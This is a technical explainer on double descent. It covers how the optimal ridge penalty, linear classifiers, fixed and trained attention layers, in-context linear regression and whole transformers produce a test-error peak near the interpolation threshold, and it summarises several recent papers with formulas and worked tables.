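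Wu and Xu determine the sign of the best λ for regression. It is negative when d > n, label noise is low, and the true weights are largest in the directions where the features vary most. If the weights are largest where the features vary least, it is positive even without noise. When n > d, it is never negative. The earlier example has 500 training examples and 1,000 features, 100 with variance 1 and 900 with variance 0.1. With no noise and all the signal in the high-variance features, the squared error is 0.024 at λ = 0 and has a minimum of 0.020 at λ ≈ −0.015.

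Classifiers on the same features behave differently, since overlapping clouds always leave a residual that acts as noise. The formula for correlated features still holds with a penalty if one inserts the new ω. For s = 2 it gives:

| Signal lies in | λ = 0 | Best λ | λ → ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong directions | 0.103 | 0.026 (infinite) | 0.026 |
| Weak directions | 0.143 | 0.103 (λ ≈ 0.14) | 0.216 |

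Averaging fails in the weak case because it doesn't account for the covariance. In this case, the strong directions contain only noise, and the average gives them too much weight.

With stronger nuisance directions, a classifier's error can also be lowest at a negative penalty. Suppose 500 examples have 50 pure-noise features with variance 1,000 and 5,000 features with variance 1 that contain a signal of strength 3. The error is 0.489 with an infinite penalty, 0.072 with none, and 0.061 at λ ≈ −2.7. Fitting the labels exactly helps here because it cancels the nuisance directions, and with many weak features, interpolation adds little error, as in benign overfitting.

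A vanishing or negative penalty can also be best in two other settings. In *The generalization error of random features regression*, Mei and Montanari (2020) study a two-layer network whose first layer is random and fixed. Above a critical signal-to-noise ratio, networks with far more weights than samples and almost no penalty have the lowest error. *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2024) covers test data from a different source than the training data. In its MNIST experiments, the best penalty became more negative as the two sources differed more.

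### What the peak tells us, and why it persists

The peak at n = d comes from the untuned estimator, not from the data, and it disappears when the ridge penalty λ is tuned. A peak in a learning curve is therefore a reason to check the penalty before concluding that more data would hurt.

Few people tune the penalty separately for every sample size and model size, and a very small penalty does little to reduce the peak. At α = 1, ω is close to √λ for small λ, so the argument of Q grows only like the fourth root of λ. With s = 2, the error at the threshold is still 0.47 for λ = 10⁻⁶ and 0.40 for λ = 10⁻⁴. The tiny ridge term that some software adds for numerical stability therefore does not remove the peak.

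A fixed penalty can also suit one model and be too weak for another. Nakkiran and colleagues trained five-layer convolutional networks of increasing width on CIFAR-100 with various strengths of weight decay, as the ridge penalty is usually called in neural networks. Networks with little or no weight decay showed double descent. With the best strength at each width, the error fell almost steadily as width increased, but no single strength was best at every width. The theorems for linear regression do not cover these networks, which were trained with the cross-entropy loss.

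Some applied work also still uses the unpenalised fit by default. Klishin, Kutz and Manohar (2026), in *Origins and mitigation of double descent in reduced order modeling*, reconstruct global sea surface temperatures from a few sensors, using 100 spatial patterns learned from past data. They tested all 16 combinations of four factors: sensor placement, measurement noise, variation outside the 100 patterns, and regularisation. The error spiked only without regularisation, and then whenever there was noise or unmodelled variation to amplify, usually near 100 sensors. They identify the common practice of matching the number of sensors to the number of patterns as the worst possible choice.

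## What happens when the classifier reads the output of a fixed attention layer?

In every model so far, the input is a single vector whose features go straight into the regression. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, takes a sequence of vectors called tokens, each representing a piece of text or a patch of an image. An attention layer averages the tokens, with weights that depend on the tokens themselves, and a linear readout turns that average into a score. If the attention layer stays fixed while the readout trains on the square loss, the training is still a least-squares problem, but its inputs no longer form Gaussian clouds. Barnfield and colleagues calculated the test error of such a classifier in the proportional limit and found that it still peaks when the number of training examples equals the number of readout weights.

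### A weak signal in a few tokens

Each input is a sequence of L tokens with d entries each. In a negative example, every entry is independent standard normal noise. In a positive example, R of the tokens also have the vector θξ added to the noise, where ξ is a fixed unit vector and θ is the signal strength. Which R tokens contain the signal varies between positive examples. A fraction π of the examples are positive. Barnfield and colleagues compare the task to finding lesions in CT scans, where the lesions are faint, rare, and in a different place in each patient.

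They compare three classifiers. The pooled classifier averages the L tokens into one vector and fits d weights. Averaging shrinks the noise to a standard deviation of 1/√L and the signal to θR/L. Multiplying the average by √L brings the noise back to standard deviation 1, and the distance between the class means is then

$$X=\frac{\theta R}{\sqrt L}.$$

The pooled classifier therefore follows the formula for unequal classes with Δ = X. The flattened classifier concatenates the tokens into one vector of Ld entries and fits a separate weight to each entry, so it has L times as many weights as the pooled classifier.

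The attention classifier has a query vector q, which sets the weight of each token $x_k$ through the softmax function:

$$s_k=\frac{e^{\beta\,q\cdot x_k}}{\sum_{l=1}^{L}e^{\beta\,q\cdot x_l}},\qquad f_q(X)=\sum_{k=1}^{L}s_kx_k .$$

The weights $s_k$ are positive and add up to 1. The readout computes the score $w\cdot f_q(X)+b$. The inverse temperature β controls how much more weight the softmax gives to tokens with a larger inner product with q. At β = 0 every token gets weight 1/L, which gives the pooled classifier. When β is very large, nearly all the weight goes to a single token.

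With L = 10, R = 1, θ = 5, β = 1 and a query equal to ξ, the signal token typically gets about 91% of the weight, compared with 10% under pooling. This raises the signal in the feature $f_q(X)$ about ninefold, from 0.5 to 4.5. The noise in each direction grows about threefold, from 0.32 to 0.91, because the average now comes mostly from one token instead of ten.

This model is simpler than the attention in real transformers, which computes a separate query for each token and transforms the tokens before averaging them. The model's single output vector serves the same purpose as the classification token in models such as BERT.

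### Two gradient steps set the query

Barnfield and colleagues use $n_0$ of the training examples to find q, then hold q fixed and fit w and b on the other $n_1$. Let α₀ be $n_0/d$, and let α be $n_1/d$, the sample ratio of the readout.

All weights start at zero. On the first gradient step q does not move, because the score does not depend on q while w is zero. The readout vector w moves towards the label-weighted sum of the pooled tokens, which is the direction of the averaging classifier. Its cosine with the signal ξ is

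$$\left(1+\frac{L}{\alpha_0(\pi\theta R)^2}\right)^{-1/2}.$$

The second step changes q. For each example, the gradient contains the covariance matrix of its tokens, applied to w and multiplied by the derivative of the loss. With the square loss and small learning rates, that derivative is close to −1 for positive examples and +1 for negative ones, so q moves along the difference between the two classes' token covariances, applied to w. If the classes are balanced, the noise contributes equally to both and cancels. This leaves the extra spread of the tokens in positive examples, where R tokens are shifted along ξ and the others are not. This term has size $\theta^2(R-R^2/L)$ and points along ξ. It vanishes if every token contains the signal, because the tokens then do not differ in a way that attention could use.

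With L = 10, R = 1, θ = 5 and balanced classes, the first step gives w a cosine of about 0.62 with the signal at α₀ = 1. The second step gives q a cosine of about 0.89, which rises to about 0.985 at α₀ = 6. In general, Barnfield and colleagues find that the gap between the cosine and 1 shrinks in proportion to 1/α₀.

If positive examples are rare, the noise no longer cancels and can turn the query away from the signal. Suppose that 10% of the examples are positive, with L = 10, R = 1 and θ = 3. For small learning rates, the noise term is 9 × 0.8 = 7.2, while the signal term, which points the other way, is only 0.1 × 8.1 = 0.81. The query therefore points away from ξ and gives the signal tokens less weight than the rest. A larger learning rate for the intercept b prevents this. With the square loss, a rate of 1 sets b to the average label after the first step, and the loss derivatives then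 average to about zero. Barnfield and colleagues also recommend a large learning rate for b with the logistic loss when positives are the minority.

### Each example has its own noise level

The softmax is nonlinear, but it depends on the tokens only through their inner products with q. The parts of the tokens perpendicular to q are independent of these inner products, and hence of the attention weights. With the weights given, the perpendicular part of $f_q(X)$ is a weighted sum of L independent standard normal vectors, plus the signal. Such a sum is again normal, and its standard deviation in each direction is

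$$c=\sqrt{s_1^2+\dots+s_L^2},$$

the length of the vector of attention weights, which the paper writes as $c_z$. It equals 1/√L if all tokens have equal weight and 1 if one token has all of it.

Take q to have length 1, with its original length included in β, and let e be the unit vector along the part of ξ perpendicular to q. The feature of an example is then

$$f_q(X)=a_q\,q+a_e\,e+c\,z ,$$

where $a_q$ and $a_e$ are two random numbers and z is a standard normal vector in the remaining d − 2 directions, independent of the label and of $a_q$, $a_e$ and c. The noise level c varies from example to example and can depend on the class. In the example with β = 1, it is about 0.9 for positive examples, where one token dominates, and roughly 0.45 for negative ones.

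The readout weights split in the same way, into $w=m_q\,q+m_e\,e+v$, with v in the remaining directions. For given $m_q$, $m_e$ and b, the orthogonal part v has to supply the leftover

$$t=y-b-m_qa_q-m_ea_e .$$

This is the same situation as with two Gaussian clouds, except that v now acts on $c\,z$ instead of z.

### The readout above the threshold

In a least-squares fit, the leverage of an example is the influence of its own label on its fitted score. The leverages of all the examples add up to the number of fitted weights, so they average 1/α. Leaving one example out of the fit shows that its leverage is $c^2\chi/(1+c^2\chi)$, where χ is the trace of the inverse of $\sum_i c_i^2z_iz_i^\top$. For α > 1, χ is therefore the solution of

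$$\frac1\alpha=\mathbb E\left[\frac{c^2\chi}{1+c^2\chi}\right].$$

If c is always 1, the solution is the inverse Wishart trace 1/(α − 1).

Fitting v lowers the average squared loss from $\mathbb E[t^2]$ to $\mathbb E[t^2/(1+c^2\chi)]$. The other three weights minimise that, which is a weighted regression of the label on $a_q$, $a_e$ and a constant. With $u=(a_q,a_e,1)$ and $p=1/(1+c^2\chi)$, the weights solve the linear system

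$$\mathbb E\big[p\,uu^\top\big]\begin{pmatrix}m_q\\ m_e\\ b\end{pmatrix}=\mathbb E\big[p\,y\,u\big],\qquad\text{and}\qquad \|v\|^2=\chi\,\frac{\mathbb E[p^2c^2t^2]}{\mathbb E[p^2c^2]} .$$

Barnfield and colleagues write the same equations in coordinates along q and ξ, which are not perpendicular. At β = 0, c is 1/√L for every example, so χ = L/(α − 1) and all the regression weights p are equal. The equations then reduce to the formula for the pooled classifier.

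If the noise level varies, examples with less noise count for more. Suppose half of the examples have c² = 1 and the other half have c² = 0.1, the values for one token and for an even average of ten tokens. At α = 2 the equation gives χ = √10, or about 3.2. The noisier examples get a regression weight of 0.24 and the others 0.76. If the leftover has variance 1 in both groups, the squared length of v is also about 3.2. If every example had the average value, c² = 0.55, the squared length would be about 1.8. Uneven noise levels always make χ larger than a constant level with the same average c², because the leverage is a concave function of c².

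The score of a new example is $S+c\|v\|G$, where $S=b+m_qa_q+m_ea_e$ and G is a standard normal number. The test error is therefore

$$(1-\pi)\,\mathbb E_-\!\left[Q\!\left(\frac{-S}{c\|v\|}\right)\right]+\pi\,\mathbb E_+\!\left[Q\!\left(\frac{S}{c\|v\|}\right)\right],$$

where the subscripts indicate averages over negative and positive examples. Barnfield and colleagues' main theorem covers smooth convex losses with a positive ridge penalty, and it assumes that the limiting equations have a unique solution that varies continuously with the weights. They obtain the ridgeless equations by taking the penalty to zero in that result.

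### Below the threshold

The paper works out the ridgeless readout only for α > 1, but the other side takes just a few more lines. With fewer examples than weights, v can supply every leftover exactly, so $c_i\,z_i\cdot v=t_i$ for each example i. Dividing by $c_i$ gives

$$z_i\cdot v=\frac{t_i}{c_i}.$$

The rows $z_i$ form an ordinary Gaussian matrix, independent of the right-hand side. By the trace formula, the shortest v that solves these equations has squared length

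$$\|v\|^2=\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb E\left[\left(\frac tc\right)^2\right].$$

The minimum-norm interpolator minimises this plus $m_q^2+m_e^2$, which again gives a linear system, with regression weights proportional to 1/c². Fitting the label of an example with a low noise level requires a longer v, because the example's noise vector is short.

The results on the two sides of the threshold agree near it. As α falls to 1 from above, χ grows without limit, the regression weights p become proportional to 1/c², and ‖v‖² approaches $\frac{\alpha}{\alpha-1}\mathbb E[(t/c)^2]$. Since c is at least 1/√L, the expectation is at most L times the average of t², so it stays finite. Therefore ‖v‖² diverges only at $n_1=d$, where the test error is one half for every query, including one that equals the signal. A better query lowers the error on both sides of the peak but doesn't move the peak.

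The flattened classifier has Ld weights, so its threshold is at $n_1=Ld$. If the signal is equally likely to appear at every position, then by symmetry least squares gives every position the same weight along ξ. The class means are again a distance X apart along this shared direction, and the noise has standard deviation 1 in all Ld directions. The flattened classifier's test error at sample ratio α is therefore exactly that of the pooled classifier at α/L.

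The table applies these formulas to L = 10, R = 1, θ = 5 and balanced classes, so X = 1.58. The last column is for an idealised attention layer whose query equals ξ and whose softmax gives all the weight to the token with the largest inner product with ξ. Then c is 1, and the feature along ξ is the largest of ten numbers. This feature has mean 1.54 and standard deviation 0.59 in negative examples. In positive examples, it is almost always the signal token's value, which has mean 5 and standard deviation 1.

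| Sample ratio α = n₁/d | Flattened | Pooled | Ideal attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.447 | 0.393 | 0.125 |
| 0.9 | 0.431 | 0.440 | 0.277 |
| 1 | 0.428 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.407 | 0.338 | 0.078 |
| 4 | 0.392 | 0.281 | 0.040 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.243 | 0.029 |
| 20 | 0.338 | 0.229 | 0.026 |
| Unlimited | 0.215 | 0.215 | 0.024 |

Right at α = 1, the flattened classifier is the best of the three, since it is still far from its own threshold.

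### The experiment with ten tokens

Barnfield and colleagues ran all three classifiers with these settings, using d = 1,000, the square loss, a ridge penalty of λ = 0.00001, and learning rates of 0.1 for the first two steps. They trained the query and the readout on equal numbers of examples, varied α up to about 6, and repeated each run eight times. The measured errors agreed closely with the theory, the test curves showed double descent, and attention had a lower error than the two baselines.

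The flattened classifier's threshold at α = 10 lies outside the plotted range, so this classifier interpolates throughout that range. The formula above gives an error that falls slowly to 0.392 near α = 4.4 and then rises to 0.397 at α = 6. The penalty keeps the pooled classifier's peak error slightly below one half. Its features have a variance of 1/10, so λ = 0.00001 acts like a penalty of 0.0001 on features with variance 1, and the ridge formula gives an error of 0.47 at α = 1. The error falls to 0.261 by α = 6.

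The measured attention curve comes from a query learned from data, which is worse than the ideal query in the table. The curve also depends on the inverse temperature, which Barnfield and colleagues do not list for this experiment. With these learning rates, the two gradient steps leave q with a length of only a few thousandths of β, so the softmax would be almost flat unless β is large or q is rescaled.

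The comparison somewhat favours attention, because the baselines train only on the second half of the data. At α = 2, the attention classifier has used 4,000 examples in total, while the pooled classifier has used 2,000. If the pooled classifier used all 4,000, its error would fall from 0.338 to 0.281.

### With unlimited readout data

As α grows, the errors of all three ridgeless classifiers approach their limits at a rate of 1/α. The pooled and flattened classifiers have the same limit, which is Q(X/2) for balanced classes, but the flattened classifier's distance from it is L times larger. In the ten-token example, the errors are approximately 0.215 + 0.30/α for pooling and 0.215 + 3.0/α for flattening, so getting within 0.01 of the limit takes about 30 examples per token entry with pooling and 300 with flattening.

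The limiting error for attention depends on the cosine between q and ξ, and a poor query can make attention worse than simple averaging. Barnfield and colleagues plot this error for L = 5, R = 1, θ = 3 and 75% positive examples, where the linear classifiers have a limiting error of 0.193. Attention's error is higher than this when the cosine is small and lower when it is moderate or large. Simulations with d = 100 and 100,000 examples agree with the calculation.

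With an unrelated query, the softmax still weights some tokens more than others, but at random. On average the signal's share of the weight remains R/L, as with pooling, while the noise level rises above 1/√L. In the extreme case, all the weight falls on one random token, which misses the signal in four out of five positive examples. More training data for the readout cannot fix this, because the information is lost in the attention layer, before the readout.

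The same formulas also give the error on sequences of a different length. Only L and R change in the distribution of the test features, and the trained weights stay the same. Barnfield and colleagues trained a model on sequences of 4 tokens and tested it on sequences of 9 and 16, with the number of signal tokens growing as √L. They report that it generalises to the longer sequences.

### Long sequences

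Attention has the largest advantage when L is large. Barnfield and colleagues show this by comparing the lowest error that each kind of classifier can reach with ideal weights. For the pooled classifier, this error depends only on X and the class proportions. It tends to zero as X grows without limit, and to the error of always guessing the larger class as X tends to zero. They prove the same two limits for the flattened classifier, provided that the signal's position is spread widely enough over the sequence. With a fixed number of signal tokens, θ must therefore grow faster than √L for either classifier's error to vanish.

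For the attention classifier, it is enough for θ to grow in proportion to log L. The L noise tokens together contribute an amount proportional to L to the softmax sum, while a signal token contributes roughly $e^{\beta\theta}$ if q = ξ, so the signal token dominates once βθ exceeds log L. For a sequence of 10,000 tokens, √L is 100 and log L is 9.2.

In an earlier version of the paper, the September 2025 preprint, Barnfield and colleagues also show that a signal strength slightly above $\sqrt{2\log L}$ suffices. This threshold is 4.3 for 10,000 tokens. The largest of L standard normal numbers is about this size, so a very sharp softmax can pick out any token that clearly exceeds it.

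In the other result, they replace the softmax with an increasing function between 0 and 1 that acts on each token separately, without dividing by the total. The classifier then needs θ to grow like √L, as the linear ones do. About half of the noise tokens have a positive inner product with q, and each of them gets a weight at least as large as the function's value at zero, so their combined noise still grows like √L. In the softmax, by contrast, a single large inner product lowers the weight of all the other tokens.

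### How many examples each feature can separate

Barnfield and colleagues also calculate the capacity of each classifier, which is the separability threshold for its features. They state the results as a conjecture, because the derivation from the equations for the logistic loss includes a heuristic step. After a change of variables, the capacity of the attention classifier is

$$\alpha^*=\max_{m_q,m_e,b}\ \frac{1}{\mathbb E\left[\left(G-\dfrac{y\,(b+m_qa_q+m_ea_e)}{c}\right)_+^2\right]},$$

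with G an independent standard normal number and the subscript + replacing negative values by zero. As in the interpolation formula, dividing by c rescales each example to a noise level of 1.

For the pooled classifier, the expression simplifies to a version of the earlier separability formula with unequal classes:

$$\alpha^*_{\text{pool}}=\max_{u,b}\ \frac{1-u^2}{\pi\,\mathbb E\big[(G-b-Xu)_+^2\big]+(1-\pi)\,\mathbb E\big[(G+b)_+^2\big]} ,$$

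where u is the cosine between the weights and the signal. The capacity of the flattened classifier is exactly L times larger, since it has L times as many weights.

They tested these predictions with L = 2, R = 1, θ = 2 and 30% positive examples, in 20 simulations with d = 2,000. The formula gives a capacity of about 3.0 for pooling and 6.1 for flattening. The capacity of attention lies between the two when the cosine between the query and the signal is 0.99. In the simulations, the training loss became positive near the predicted points. With a poorly aligned query, attention has a lower capacity than pooling, which is consistent with the result for test error.

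As with the Gaussian clouds, separability does not move the peak of the square loss. In this example, the pooled classifier can separate three examples per weight, but its error still peaks at one example per weight.

### Reused data and larger architectures

The theory requires the readout to be fitted on data that was not used to learn the query q. Otherwise q would depend on the noise in those examples, and the vectors $z_i$ would no longer be independent of the attention weights. In experiments, however, Barnfield and colleagues found the same behaviour whether they fitted the readout on the same data or on new data. They used L = 10, R = 3, θ = 3, balanced classes, d = 500 and a ridge penalty of 0.01, and replaced the two gradient steps with two passes through the data using Adam, a standard optimiser for neural networks.

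They also compared the simple model with three larger ones:

- a full self-attention layer, with trainable matrices for queries, keys and values, whose outputs they average over the tokens;
- the same layer followed by a hidden layer of ReLU units, which set negative values to zero;
- a network with two attention layers of four heads each, where a head is a separate set of attention weights.

In each case they trained the whole network, then froze everything except the readout and refitted it on the fixed features by regularised least squares. After two passes through the data, the simple model had the lowest error, which they suggest may be because the other models have many more parameters. After 100 passes, the larger models did better. Their learning curves still had a shape similar to the simple model's, including the double descent.

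## Does the peak appear when the attention weights themselves are trained?

In the models that theorists can solve, training the attention weights moves the peak but does not remove it. A readout on a fixed attention layer has d weights, so its test error peaks at d training examples. A matrix that compares d-dimensional tokens has about d² weights, and fitting it moves the peak to a number of examples of order d². For d = 1,000, the peak moves from a thousand examples to around a million.

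The relevant parameter count is the number of independent weights that can change the output. An attention layer has a key matrix K and a query matrix Q, but its scores depend only on the product $K^\top Q$, so the two matrices count as one. Low rank reduces the count further. Troiani, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental limits of learning in sequence multi-index models and deep attention networks*, analyse stacks of attention layers whose matrices have a small fixed rank P, which leaves only Pd weights per layer. A number of examples proportional to d is then enough to predict better than chance, and different layers reach that point at different sample sizes. Their learner is Bayes-optimal, meaning it averages over all weights that agree with the data. More data cannot hurt such a learner on average, so its error has no peak.

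### In-context regression with linear attention

A language model can often work out a new task from a few examples in its input while its weights stay fixed, which is called in-context learning. Lu, Letey and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, study a minimal version in which every input sequence is a small regression problem. The sequence contains ℓ pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, where $y_i = w\cdot x_i$ plus noise, followed by a new input x whose y the model has to predict. The task vector w varies between sequences, so the model must infer it from the pairs.

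The model is one layer of linear attention, which uses the inner products of keys and queries directly as weights, without a softmax. Lu and colleagues set one group of its weights to zero, because the symmetry of the data suggests that zero is their best value. The prediction is then

$$\hat y=\frac1\ell\sum_{i=1}^{\ell}y_i\left(x_i^\top Mx+y_i\,m\cdot x\right),$$

where the d-by-d matrix M and the vector m hold all the weights that still matter. This is a complicated function of the data but a linear function of M and m. Define the vector

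$$t=\frac d\ell\sum_{i=1}^{\ell}y_ix_i .$$

The first part of the prediction is a weighted sum of the d² products $x_at_b$, one for each pair of coordinates, and the second part adds d more features. Fitting the layer to n sequences with the square loss and a ridge penalty is therefore ordinary ridge regression with n examples and d² + d weights.

These features suit the task. The entries of the inputs have variance 1/d, so t is close to w when the context is long. A weight of 1 on each product $x_at_a$ and 0 on all the others then gives a prediction close to w·x. In a shorter context, each entry of t also contains noise with variance $q = (1+\sigma^2)d/\ell$, where σ² is the variance of the label noise.

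Lu and colleagues let three quantities grow with d. The context length ℓ grows in proportion to d because far fewer than d pairs cannot determine w. The number k of distinct training tasks also grows in proportion to d, since the training tasks have to cover every direction. The number of sequences n grows like d², to match the number of weights. The sample ratio is therefore α = n/d², up to a correction that vanishes for large d.

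Their general formula for the ridgeless error involves the Stieltjes transform of the Marchenko–Pastur law. If every training sequence has its own task, so that k is much larger than d, it simplifies to

$$\text{squared test error}=\begin{cases}B(1-\alpha)+\dfrac{N}{1-\alpha} & \text{for } \alpha<1,\\[2ex] \dfrac{\alpha N}{\alpha-1} & \text{for } \alpha>1,\end{cases}\qquad B=\frac1{1+q},\quad N=1+\sigma^2-B .$$

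This is the earlier regression formula, with the unavoidable noise included. B is the part of the label variance that the best possible M explains, and N is the part it leaves unexplained. The table uses σ² = 0.01, where always predicting zero gives an error of 1.01.

| Sample ratio α = n/d² | Error with contexts of 10d pairs | Error with contexts of d pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 1.27 |
| 0.9 | 1.11 | 5.17 |
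| 1 | infinite | infinite |
| 1.1 | 1.12 | 5.64 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 1.02 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.57 |
| Unlimited | 0.10 | 0.51 |

A context that leaves w uncertain affects the fit as noisy labels do, even when the labels are nearly exact. Near the threshold the error is about N/|1 − α|, so short contexts raise the peak. They also remove the first descent, which exists only if B > N. For small σ², this requires slightly more than d pairs per context.

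Even with unlimited pretraining, the error levels off at 0.10 for contexts of 10d pairs, while the best possible method, ridge regression within each context, reaches 0.011. A single linear attention layer only averages the vectors $y_ix_i$ and does not correct for the covariance of the inputs in that context.

A second peak can appear if the training data contain only k tasks, with k < d. In long contexts, t is then always close to one of k vectors, so only dk combinations of the features vary strongly. The rest vary only through the small noise in t. As contexts grow, the error on tasks seen in training diverges when the number of sequences, n, equals dk. With d = 100 and k = 50, that is 5,000 sequences, half as many as at the main peak.

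When k is at most d, the ridgeless error is larger on new tasks than on familiar ones. For every n above dk, the error on new tasks grows without limit as contexts get longer, because the fit uses large weights along the weak directions to absorb label noise, and a new task vector has a full-sized component along those directions. This problem disappears once k exceeds d. With very long contexts and very many sequences, the error on new tasks then equals the error on familiar ones.

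Lu and colleagues derive these results with random matrix theory, using some heuristic steps. Simulations with d = 100, averaged over 10 runs, agree with the curves. A ridge penalty lowers the peak.

They also trained complete models with the Adam optimiser, using the square loss, inputs with d = 20, 40 or 80 entries, and contexts of d pairs. The models were a linear attention layer with separate key, query and value matrices, a softmax attention layer, and transformers with two or three blocks. All of them showed double descent. At the larger sizes, the linear layer's peak was close to n = d², although the layer has about 3d² weights, so the effective parameter count predicts the peak better than the raw count. In all the architectures, the number of sequences at the interpolation threshold grew as a power of d, with fitted exponents of 1.87 for the linear layer, 1.66 for the softmax layer,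 and 2.13 and 2.08 for the transformers, compared with 2 in the theory.

### Attention weights that depend only on position

The token dimension does not always enter the count. In *Mapping of attention mechanisms to a generalized Potts model*, Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2023) study masked language modelling, in which a model predicts a hidden token from the others. They use factored attention, where the attention weights depend on the tokens' positions but not their content. This layer has exactly the form of the conditional probabilities in a generalised Potts model, a physics model in which each site takes one of several values and interacts with the other sites.

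To calculate the test loss, Rende and colleagues replace the tokens with correlated Gaussian numbers, one for each of L positions, and always hide the same position. The layer then needs one weight for each visible position, and training it with the square loss is ridge regression of the hidden number on the visible ones. They solve this regression with the replica method, a heuristic technique from statistical physics. The predicted loss peaks when the number of samples M equals L, and the average over 30 simulated training sets matches this prediction.

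The test loss has no first descent. It rises from the start, peaks at M = L and then falls steadily. Rende and colleagues attribute this to noise in the inputs, since in masked language modelling the label is itself one of the tokens. This noise can be strong. In their Gaussian model, the inverse covariance matrix has ν > 2 on its diagonal and random couplings elsewhere. The hidden token has total variance $(\nu-\sqrt{\nu^2-4})/2$, of which 1/ν remains when all the other tokens are known. At ν = 3 the two variances are 0.382 and 0.333, so the visible tokens explain only 13% of the variance, too little for a first descent.

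In a second experiment, Rende and colleagues trained factored attention on a classification task with discrete tokens, using 20 positions, 20 possible values and the cross-entropy loss with little regularisation. The test loss, averaged over 30 runs, again rose, peaked and fell. The peak was at the separability threshold, as it is for linear classifiers with the logistic loss, rather than at M = L.

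### A trained softmax layer

Both calculations so far reduce to linear regression. With a softmax over trained scores, the training problem is no longer convex. *Single-Head Attention in High Dimensions* (Boncoraglio, Erba and colleagues, 2025) solves such a case in the limit where n grows like d². The layer uses one weight matrix W for both keys and queries, so the score of tokens $x_a$ and $x_b$ is proportional to $x_a^\top WW^\top x_b$. The training data come from a layer of the same kind, with a fixed matrix S₀ and noise in its scores. The task is regression with the square loss and weight decay, and the trained layer learns to reproduce either the attention weights of the data-generating layer or its output tokens.

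The counting rule gives a first estimate of the interpolation threshold. The symmetric matrix $WW^\top$ has about d²/2 free entries. A sequence of T tokens has T(T + 1)/2 different scores, and adding a constant to all of them does not change the softmax, so each sequence supplies T(T + 1)/2 − 1 equations. The two counts match at

$$n=\frac{d^2}{T^2+T-2}.$$

The true threshold can be lower, because $WW^\top$ has no negative eigenvalues and so cannot match every set of scores. Boncoraglio and colleagues derive a formula that gives the value above for a noiseless target of full rank, and half that value when the noise is much larger than the target. For sequences of two tokens and d = 100, these thresholds are 2,500 and 1,250 sequences.

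A peak appears around the threshold when the weight decay is small. Boncoraglio and colleagues describe it as oddly asymmetric. With stronger weight decay, the error falls steadily as samples are added. Their predictions closely matched the training loss and test error obtained with Adam at d = 100. Gradient-based training therefore found solutions as good as the predicted global minimum, even though the loss is non-convex.

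The theory also gives the eigenvalues of the trained matrix. Up to a constant factor, $WW^\top$ has the same spectrum as

$$\left(S_0+\delta Z-\epsilon I\right)_+ ,$$

where Z is a symmetric matrix of Gaussian noise and the subscript + replaces negative eigenvalues by zero. The noise level δ comes from the limited training set, and the cutoff ε comes from the penalty. With few samples, most eigenvalues are zero and the matrix has low rank. As n grows, eigenvalues that belong to the target separate from the mass of noise. Simulations at d = 200 gave the same distributions.

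The cutoff exists because weight decay on W is equivalent to a penalty on the sum of the eigenvalues of $WW^\top$, which favours low-rank matrices. If the target has a rank p₀ much smaller than d, the layer needs on the order of p₀d examples, whereas a layer that trains the full matrix directly, with a penalty on its squared entries, needs on the order of d². The form of the penalty can therefore change the effective count, even when both layers can represent the same target.

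Scaling laws are power-law relations between a model's error and the amount of data. Boncoraglio and colleagues obtain them from targets whose eigenvalues decay like $i^{-\gamma}$, with γ > 1/2. If the penalty is very small and n lies well between d and d², the error above its floor behaves like

$$\left(\frac nd\right)^{-1+1/(2\gamma)}+\left(\frac n{d^2}\right)^{2/5}.$$

The first term falls because more data lets the layer recover weaker eigenvalues of the target. With γ = 0.75, it shrinks like $n^{-1/3}$, so halving it takes eight times as much data. The second term rises with n and eventually exceeds the first. Well beyond d² samples, the excess error falls like d²/n. A learning curve can thus follow a power law and still show double descent.

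Boncoraglio and colleagues present their main results as claims with a proof sketch. The scaling laws also rest on the conjecture that the formulas remain valid when n does not grow exactly like d². Simulations at d = 200 support them.

### Memorising the training data

Two other proved results concern how attention fits its training data. Liao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interpolation Error of Nonlinear Attention versus Linear Regression*, calculate a training error, so their theorem does not directly show whether test error peaks. They also keep the attention weights fixed at the identity matrix plus a rank-one matrix. The n tokens of a sequence are the examples. Each token is its target times a signal vector μ, plus noise, and a ridge regression predicts the targets from the attention layer's outputs. With targets of +1 and −1, the tokens follow the model of two clouds.

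The baseline model fits the same targets to the raw tokens. Without a penalty, its training loss is the one derived earlier for two clouds. When the tokens are pure noise, fitting the attention outputs leaves a larger training error than fitting the raw tokens. This gap closes when the tokens contain a signal and the attention weights align with it, and in some settings attention has the smaller error.

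Attention also fits better when the nonlinearity applied to its scores has a larger linear component, which Liao and colleagues measure by averaging the product of the nonlinearity's input and output over standard normal inputs. With a cosine, which has no linear component, increasing the token dimension or the signal hardly reduces the training error.

Magen, Shang and colleagues (2024) prove in *Benign Overfitting in Single-Head Attention* that a single softmax head with trained attention weights can overfit benignly in classification with noisy labels. Under their conditions, two steps of gradient descent are enough, and a minimum-norm or max-margin solution can also overfit benignly. Benign overfitting occurs if and only if the ratio of signal token length to noise token length is large enough.

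### Experiments on whole transformers

The first evidence of the peak in complete transformers came from translation. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, trained six-layer transformers on 160,000 German–English sentence pairs and on 200,000 English–French pairs. They varied the embedding dimension, kept the hidden layers four times as wide, and trained every model for 80,000 gradient steps without dropout. On the German–English data, the test loss peaked at an intermediate width even without added label noise.

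Training on 18,000 sentences instead of 4,000 lowered most of the curve but moved the peak to wider models, because fitting more sentences takes more weights. At some widths, the model trained on the larger set therefore did worse.

Nobody knows the effective number of weights in such a network, so Nakkiran and colleagues instead measure the effective model complexity of a training procedure, which is the largest number of samples on which it reaches a training error close to zero. They conjecture that test error can peak where this number equals the size of the training set. For ridgeless linear regression, this predicts a peak at n = d. For a deep network, the number also depends on the optimiser and the training time, so a peak can appear during the training of a single model, as they found in image classifiers. *Deep Double Descent* leaves the mechanism in deep networks open, and Huang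 and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, still describe the theory of large networks as incomplete.

*Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) reproduces the translation result, with a peak in test error on both language pairs, again after 80,000 steps. It also reports a peak in how fast the output changes when a training input moves slightly. For a linear model, this sensitivity is the length of w, which is greatest at the interpolation threshold.

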